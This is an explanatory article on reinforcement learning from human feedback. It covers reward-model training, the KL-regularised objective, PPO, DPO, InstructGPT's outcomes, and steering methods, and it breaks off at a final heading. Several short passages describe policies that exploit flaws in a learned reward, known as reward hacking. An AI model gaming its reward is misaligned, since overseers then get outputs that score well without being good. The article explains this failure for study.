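# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the baseline for dimension-specific preference steering

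## What RLHF is and what dimension-specific steering would change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to predict which answer a rater will pick. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well with this predictor, which gives each answer a single number. "Dimension-specific preference steering" is a loose name for methods that replace that number with something finer, such as separate controls for length or caution, or a model of what a particular user prefers.

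### From imitation to comparison

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Drawing one token after another produces a response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by acting and collecting rewards, and its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, and training shifts probability from some responses to others.

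Pretraining, the first phase of training, teaches a model to continue text from the web rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

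The simplest kind of later training is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. This gets a model to answer questions, but imitation has limits as a training objective. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that it does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to copy weak examples along with strong ones.

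Reinforcement learning needs a reward rather than examples to copy, but a suitable reward can be hard to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to scramble an egg or clean a table. Nobody knows how to write a formula for success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula is easy to write, but a system that maximises it will often score well without cleaning the table. Summarisation researchers had an automatic score, ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, but critics had found that it tracked human judgement poorly.

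People can recognise a good result even when they could not produce it themselves. Christiano and colleagues found that, in some domains, it is also easier for people to compare two results than to give one an absolute score. This is why RLHF uses comparisons.

### The three stages

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model a basic ability to respond. Developers keep a copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy, as a fixed point of comparison for later training.

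Next, developers sample two or more responses to each of many prompts and ask raters which they prefer. They then train a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single score instead of text, to predict these choices. This usually involves the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other.

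In the last stage, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the reference policy. The method is practical because no person has to judge each response during this stage. Christiano and colleagues considered direct human scoring prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. After this stage, developers can collect comparisons of the new model's responses and repeat the process.

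### From backflips to chatbots

Researchers had worked on learning from human ratings well before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up. Their contractors compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, the system learned most of the tasks without access to the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, though the researchers had no obvious formula for rewarding one.

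Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Their raters preferred a fairly small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Part of the gain came from the RLHF models learning to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%. The researchers noted that whether a shorter or longer summary is better depends on how much a reader values conciseness over coverage, but their reward model could not take each reader's preference into account.

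Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from a single task to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed in. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that came in three sizes. Raters preferred even the smallest model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger and had none of this training. The researchers cautioned that the models followed the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than any broader notion of human values.

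ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and in early 2023 most of the interest in post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a product, was in RLHF. It has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert lists three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (where RLHF dominates), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. He says preference training is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. That is a narrower job than RLHF once had, but it covers the matters on which people most legitimately differ, unlike arithmetic, where everyone needs the same answer.

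### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a hundred raters see the same prompt and the same two answers, a short one (S) and a detailed one (D). Eighty pick S and twenty pick D.

Lambert prints a pair of answers to the question of how to sleep better, neither of them wrong, that suggests what these might look like. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a plan under headings, with steps for tonight, daily habits, a rule of thumb and a note about seeing a clinician if the problem persists.

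In ordinary RLHF, the reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but nothing about the person who chose or what they wanted the answer for. The best it can do is score S above D by a gap that matches the 80% share, and the policy then shifts towards S for everyone who asks. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that fitting an average preference treats the variation between people as noise when it is signal.

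Whether they are right about this prompt depends on why the twenty chose D, which the 80-to-20 split doesn't show. They may have clicked carelessly, in which case averaging correctly gives everyone S. They may have slept badly for years and already heard the short answer many times. Or the choice may depend on the setting, and the same person would want S on a phone at midnight and D at a desk the next morning.

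A conditioned system has an extra input, such as a requested level of detail or a record of the rater's earlier choices, so it can learn to favor S for some people or settings and D for others. This works only if the extra input is related to the difference in preferences. If the input is each rater's age and the split has nothing to do with age, the system still learns only the average preference.

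### Scoring, steering and personalising

Scoring a model's outputs on several dimensions is a form of measurement. Raters in the summarisation study graded summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall quality. Those in the InstructGPT study marked, among other things, whether a response made up facts or gave harmful advice. Researchers could use the grades to see where their models had improved, but users gained no control over these dimensions because both projects trained on a single reward.

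Splitting the reward into separate scores does not necessarily change this. If a developer scores brevity and completeness separately and then adds the scores with fixed weights, a step called scalarisation, the result is again a single number. The weights determine whether the reward favours S or D, and every user gets the developer's choice.

Steering changes a model's behaviour along a chosen dimension at the time of use. For example, a user sets the level of detail and the response changes to match, ideally with its accuracy and tone unchanged. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this controllability, meaning that the model's behaviour varies systematically with preferences the user specifies. The paper contrasts this with alignment to one fixed preference, and gives helpfulness against conciseness as an example of a trade-off that ordinary RLHF fixes in advance. Sorensen and colleagues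 define steerability more generally, calling a model steerable if its response to a prompt faithfully reflects a given attribute. Steering doesn't require the model to know anything about the user, so someone who would prefer a detailed response but doesn't know it gets the default.

Personalisation removes that burden by inferring the setting from evidence about the user, such as past choices. It may not use named dimensions. For example, a reward model that takes the user as an input can predict that this person will pick D without having any component labelled "length".

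The literature does not always separate steering from personalisation, and some methods combine them. *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (2025) computes a steering direction from a user's history, so it personalises by steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, classifies personalisation as a form of steering. The distinction is useful when something goes wrong, because the two can fail in different ways. A steering control can fail to change the quality it names, or can change other qualities as well. A personalised system can have excellent controls and still guess wrong about what the person wants.

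Dimension-specific preference steering covers a family of methods. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, sort steering methods by whether they change the model's inputs, weights or internal representations. Telling a model to answer in two sentences changes its input. The method in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) changes the weights, using stored adjustments for helpfulness and harmlessness that a user can scale up or down. Steering vectors change the representations by adding a direction to the model's internal activations as it generates text.

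Prompting is the simplest of these methods and a serious competitor to the rest. According to Wu and colleagues, changing weights or representations has often worked less well than prompting, for instance at introducing or suppressing a concept, and they try to close that gap in their paper. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, still describe the practical generality of steering vectors as poorly understood. A brevity control is therefore worth building only if it is at least more precise or more convenient than typing "keep it short".

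Ouyang and colleagues, who used RLHF themselves, suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. They also thought it promising to combine RLHF with existing steering techniques such as control codes, which are tags in the input that select a style or topic.

### Where RLHF can fail

Controlling each quality separately would address some of RLHF's problems but is irrelevant to others. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), the standard survey of these problems, groups them by the step where they arise: the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. A short fourth group covers problems with training the reward model and the policy together. The survey also marks each problem as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental,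 meaning that a full solution would no longer be RLHF, though it acknowledges that this distinction is not sharp. By a count of its entries, ten of the 23 problems are fundamental, including four of the five that concern the reward model, the highest share of any group.

Human feedback can be flawed because raters get tired, miss errors in difficult material and can mistake a confident answer for a correct one. Comparisons also lose information because they don't record how much a rater cares. Casper and colleagues imagine an option A that evaluators always value at 1, and an option B that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%. Comparisons favour A, though B is worth 4 on average. The eighty votes for S could likewise be mild preferences and the twenty for D strong ones.

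The reward model can be wrong even when the labels are honest and accurate. Many scoring rules fit the same set of choices, and training may settle on one that rewards the wrong feature. The policy then finds responses that exploit the mistake. Policy failures are those that would remain even if the reward were correct. The model behaves badly in situations unlike its training, gives way to hostile prompts, or loses variety in its answers.

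Most steering and personalisation proposals address a single item in this taxonomy, the claim that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental, which would mean that fully solving it requires a method other than RLHF. That depends partly on what counts as RLHF, because a reward model that takes the user as an extra input still learns from human comparisons, and a policy can still be trained against it in the usual way.

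Dimension-specific steering inherits RLHF's feedback problems. If some of the eighty raters chose S because it sounded confident, even though it was wrong, a brevity control trained on their votes will produce confident errors at the short setting. If a developer replaces one learned score with five, each of the five is still an imperfect proxy that training can exploit.

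## Learning one reward from pairwise comparisons

Most reward models use the same formula to turn raters' choices into the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking things that people had compared in pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Each response to a prompt x has a score r. For two responses a and b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

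P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the formula from a model of noisy choice. The rater perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the formula above gives the probability of picking a.

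The odds that S beats D are the probability that S wins divided by the probability that it loses. Under the formula, these odds equal e raised to the power of the reward gap between S and D, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If S wins by eighty votes to twenty, the odds are 4 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

The votes determine only this gap. S could score 1.39 and D 0, or S 101.39 and D 100, because a constant added to both cancels in the subtraction. A reward of 2 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. The constant can also differ between prompts, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point for InstructGPT, which they did by shifting the rewards until the demonstrations their labellers had written averaged 0.

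### Turning a language model into a reward model

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This means multiplying together the probabilities of all the choices and maximising the product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

loss(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺; θ) − r(x, y⁻; θ))

N is the number of comparisons, and Σ adds up one term per comparison. In each term, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, which determine the score r, and log is the natural logarithm. A comparison adds little to the loss if the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and a lot if it scores much lower.

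Suppose the current gap between S and D is d. Each vote for S pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − σ(d), and each vote for D pushes it down with a force of σ(d). At d = ln 4, σ(d) is 0.8, so the eighty votes for S push up with a total force of 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the twenty for D push down with 20 × 0.8 = 16. These forces balance, so training settles there. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this result. The loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted vote shares. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so training gets as close to the observed vote shares as the available scores allow, even when no scores fit them exactly.

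Ouyang and colleagues removed a language model's last layer, which converts an internal representation of the text into next-token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single score instead. In the standard design, which Lambert sets out in code, the network reads the prompt and response together and computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation at the final token. The same network scores the two responses separately, and their scores are combined only in the loss.

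A reward model can be smaller than the model it trains. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for all their policies, the largest of which had 175 billion, because it saved computing power and larger reward models could be unstable to train. Developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons when training the reward model, to keep it from memorising them.

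### InstructGPT's labellers

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They picked people who did well on a test of sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and ability to spot harmful outputs. The researchers gave the contractors detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

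Labellers had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts where this was very unclear. When criteria conflicted, for instance because a user asked for something harmful, the labels used to train the reward model put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations of the finished system, labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about.

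The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which was quicker than judging separate pairs. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response appeared in several closely related comparisons. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

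Training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Disagreement limits a reward model's accuracy because no single prediction can match two people who chose differently. At 72.6% agreement, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual labeller between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement comes from pairs that split labellers evenly, and the higher figure applies if every pair splits them in the same proportion. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time, which is about as well as one labeller's choice predicts another's.

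### Collecting comparisons and testing reward models today

Developers now buy much of this data from specialist companies. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, in which comparisons arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and vendor refine the instructions during the first weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data than of the later data. Language models also supply preference labels. In academic studies these work about as well as human labels, but leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

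Agreement between people has not changed much. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, two checkers working independently on pairs agreed around 80% of the time.

How developers handle disagreements matters as much as how many there are. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a benchmark in which three annotators labelled each item and the researchers discarded the 15% with conflicting preferences. This makes sense for a test that needs clear answers, but it would distort training data. Suppose many pairs split 80/20, like S and D, and a developer keeps only those where three random raters agree. All three pick the majority's answer 51.2% of the time and the minority's 0.8% of the time, so the remaining labels favour the majority by 64 to 1. The fitted reward gap triples from ln 4 to ln 64, or about 4.16, which implies near-consensus in a population where one person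 in five disagrees.

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking whether it scores a good response above a bad one. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), paired chosen and rejected responses to prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% on these. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A sixth category contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1, but got only 66.3%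 on precise instructions.

Evidence is mixed on whether a good benchmark score means that a reward model is useful. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 produced policies of similar quality. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they started from a different model than the policy did, such as another fine-tuned version of the same base model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported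 that, among top models, higher scores on the first *RewardBench* were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

These benchmarks also don't measure most of what the raters of S and D disagree about. Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers partly because preferences are subjective. If S and D are both correct, a reward model could score perfectly on accuracy and still rank either one higher.

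### Preferences that do not fit on one scale

The Bradley–Terry model puts every response to a prompt on a single scale, so the ranking must be consistent and the odds must multiply. If S beats a medium-length answer, M, by 4 to 1 and M beats D by 4 to 1, then S must beat D by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues show that vote shares fit the model if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every comparison equal the ratio of the two responses' numbers.

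Cyclic preferences violate this condition. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because A cannot score higher than itself.

None of the raters needs to be confused for this to happen. Imagine three people who rank the answers as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
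| 3 | C | A | B |

Three raters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences, established long ago that such cycles can happen. Researchers still typically treat a cycle as noise around a single true ordering, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a study of cycles in models' own choices. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally on the three comparisons has its lowest loss when A, B and C all get the same reward, so it predicts an even split on each comparison even though the raters decided each by two to one.

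One person can also produce a cycle by changing criteria between comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test cases this way from existing ratings of honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. The researchers switched the criteria themselves, so these cases show how a cycle can arise but not how often raters produce one.

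The same work proposes scoring pairs of responses directly, so that the score for A against B doesn't constrain the score for C against A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on such scores. The drawback is that a response no longer has a score of its own, only a score against another response.

### Inconsistent choices and uneven noise

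The Bradley–Terry model allows people to be inconsistent, but it assumes that their inconsistency depends only on the difference in reward between the two options, so votes split when the rewards are close and become nearly unanimous as the difference grows.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use stored information about them, provides a small test of the model. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, though participants still reversed about a quarter of their strong preferences.

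The noise can also depend on how hard the answers are to compare and how careful the rater is. Most people can quickly tell which of two one-line answers they prefer. With two long legal analyses, the same gap in quality will probably produce more mistaken votes, which move the result closer to 50–50 and lead the reward model to learn a smaller gap. Careless raters have the same effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no underlying preference at all on some questions. Their choices on those questions still enter the loss as ordinary votes.

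One possible remedy is to ask raters how strongly they prefer one response over the other. Meta did this for Llama 2 and subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a larger gap than a weak one. According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as they scaled up.

### Undecided raters or divided groups

Two different populations can produce the 80/20 split between S and D. In one, every rater is undecided and picks S with a probability of 80%. In the other, eighty people always want S and twenty always want D. The expected loss has the same eighty terms for S and twenty for D in both cases, so the fitted reward gap is 1.39 either way. A policy that always gives S does little harm to each user in the first population, but in the second it gives a fifth of users the answer they don't want every time.

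Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two populations, because decided raters would always repeat their choice and undecided raters would do so only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't help, since two people picked at random agree about 68% of the time in either population. The 68.0% in the memory study matches what undecided raters would produce if every pair split 80/20, but the study had only ten people answering questions about memory, so it can't show whether raters are undecided on other prompts.

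A third answer can show that the model doesn't fit the votes. If the eighty rank S first, M second and D third, and the twenty rank them in reverse, each of the three pairs splits 80/20. But the Bradley–Terry model can't give 80% for S over M and M over D without giving 94% for S over D. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, its best fit predicts about 73% for the first two and 87% for the third, instead of 80% for all three.

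This misfit doesn't prove that there are two groups, because unusual noise could also cause it. Hidden context is an influence on the choice, such as group membership, that is missing from the reward model's input. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that recovering the hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, rather than pairwise choices alone. Ouyang and colleagues had such rankings, but their loss splits each one into pairs and sums over them, which discards the information about which choices came from the same person.

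## Training the model against the learned reward

Training the policy only to maximise the reward model's score would cause two problems. A reward model is most reliable on text like the responses its raters compared, so a policy that drifts far from that text can get high scores for bad answers. The policy would also settle on a single response to each prompt. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses that split raters 51 to 49, where a policy that maximises expected reward produces the majority's choice every time. RLHF therefore penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

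### The objective and its solution

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference policy's probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is an average over responses drawn from the policy, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the weight of the divergence against the reward, so a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

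The policy that maximises J has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit to earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

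Xiao and colleagues prove this by rearranging the objective. The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so it can go inside the same logarithm as the penalty:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The bottom of the fraction is Z(x) times π*(y|x). Taking Z(x) out of the logarithm leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

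Developers can't just calculate π*, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared:

π*(S|x) / π*(D|x) = [π_ref(S|x) / π_ref(D|x)] × exp((r(x, S) − r(x, D))/β)

The trained policy's odds of S over D equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

### From 80% to near-certainty

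Suppose the reference policy gives S and D half the time each. An 80 to 20 vote split produces a reward gap of ln 4, so the factor is exp(ln 4/β), or 4^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, and the policy gives S 80% of the time, matching the votes. At β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and it gives S about 94% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, and it almost never gives D.

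Smaller majorities grow in the same way:

| Raters who prefer S | Policy gives S at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The reward model here has learned the vote shares perfectly, and the policy is the best possible one under the objective. Suppose S has a reward of 1.39 and D has a reward of 0. At β = 1, a policy that stays at 50/50 has an average reward of 0.69 and no penalty, so J is 0.69. A policy that always gives S has a reward of 1.39 and a penalty of 0.69, so its J is also 0.69. The 80/20 policy has a higher J than both, at 0.92. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always giving S is only 0.07, so the best policy almost never gives D.

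Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. With that value, the formula gives odds of 4⁵⁰ to 1 for S, a 31-digit number. Real training stops well before reaching such odds, so this figure describes the direction of training and not the finished model. The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Developers sometimes make the trained policy the new reference and continue training, which has a similar effect to lowering β. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds of this with the same reward lead to the same solution as one round with β divided by k. Two rounds at β = 1 would therefore take S to 94%. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference produced a significantly higher true reward than lowering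 β did.

### One step of proximal policy optimisation

Since developers can't calculate π*, they approach it through many small updates. The algorithm behind InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), repeats four operations.

First, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. InstructGPT used batches of 512 prompts, and the whole run took roughly 500 batches, or about 256,000 responses to some 31,000 different prompts.

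The reward model scores each finished response, and the system subtracts a penalty of β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) from that score. Ouyang and colleagues applied this penalty at every token.

Third, the system estimates each response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected reward from the text so far. InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model. The comparison matters because a score of 2 is better than usual on a prompt where the policy tends to get 1, but worse than usual on one where it tends to get 3.

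Fourth, the system adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. Once a good token has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further no longer increases the objective on that batch. The same applies to a bad token that has become 20% less probable. This stops one lucky batch from changing the policy too much.

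In the example of S and D with β = 1, and with each answer treated as one token, the policy begins at 50/50 with an expected reward of 0.69, so S has an advantage of about 0.69 and D of about −0.69. Clipping removes the incentive to go beyond 60% for S and 40% for D on this batch. In the next batch, at 60/40, the penalty lowers S's reward by 0.18 because S is now more common than in the reference policy, and raises D's by 0.22 because D is rarer. This shrinks the gap between their rewards from 1.39 to 0.98. At 80/20, both answers have a reward of 0.92 after the penalty, so neither has an advantage and the policy stops changing.

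The clip compares the policy with its own recent version, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty compares the policy with the fixed reference policy and determines where training should end.

PPO takes a lot of compute because it runs four networks (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function) and needs new responses throughout training. It can also be unstable. Newer algorithms simplify parts of PPO. GRPO, for example, drops the value function and compares each response with others to the same prompt. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), many of these algorithms, PPO included, maximise approximations of the objective, so π* only approximately describes the policies they produce.

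### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model to pick the best of n responses, without training the policy. It is a useful check on the reward model because problems with reinforcement learning can't affect the result.

If the model writes S and D equally often, the user gets D only when all n responses are D. The user gets S 75% of the time with two responses, 94% with four and 99.998% with 16. A 51–49 split among raters would give the same percentages as an 80–20 split, since the reward model only has to score S higher.

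Rafailov and colleagues found that best-of-n performed well, and that its gains on a dialogue task levelled off at about 128 samples. But they considered it impractical for everyday use even at moderate n, because every question requires generating n complete responses.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

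r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted choice. S and D answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and the term that nobody could calculate cancels. The rest goes straight into the loss for training a reward model:

loss(π) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

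The quantity β log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward. Training raises the probability of the response the rater chose, y⁺, relative to the one they rejected, y⁻. Comparisons that the policy currently gets wrong have more influence.

DPO removes the separate reward model, the value function and the need to generate new responses during training. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model, the reference policy and β, and still pools all the raters' choices. With eighty votes for S and twenty for D, the loss is lowest when β times the change in the log-odds of S over D, relative to the reference policy, equals ln 4. If the reference policy starts at 50/50, the odds of S are again 4 to the power 1/β, so DPO amplifies the majority exactly as RLHF does.

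If every rater picks S, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the policy that minimizes the loss never gives D, however high β is. Unanimous votes are common because developers often collect only one label per pair, as Ouyang and colleagues did for most of theirs. A separate reward model has no finite best score for such a pair either, but its scores are finite once training stops, so the KL penalty can limit how far the policy follows them.

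In early tests on summarizing Reddit posts, DPO did better than PPO. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, and human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models tested had at most 6 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies that found DPO weaker than methods that use a reward model. One likely reason is that PPO learns from the policy's current responses, while DPO learns from a fixed set of responses that another model may have written.

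### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. On tasks whose answers should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased on two tests of stereotyping. Training took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining had needed.

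Other abilities got worse, a cost that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. These are results for the largest models, without examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over passages (F1 score) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
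| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |

Reinforcement learning caused only part of this decline. On DROP, most of the decline was already present in the model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. On SQuADv2, PPO accounted for a larger share.

To reduce these losses, the researchers also trained the model during PPO to predict text from GPT-3's original training data (last column). This recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and raised HellaSwag above its starting point, with little effect on labellers' preferences, but DROP barely improved. Raising β was much less effective. In tests on the smallest model, even a β of 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty only compares the two policies on the training prompts,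 so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't exercise.

### Loss of variety

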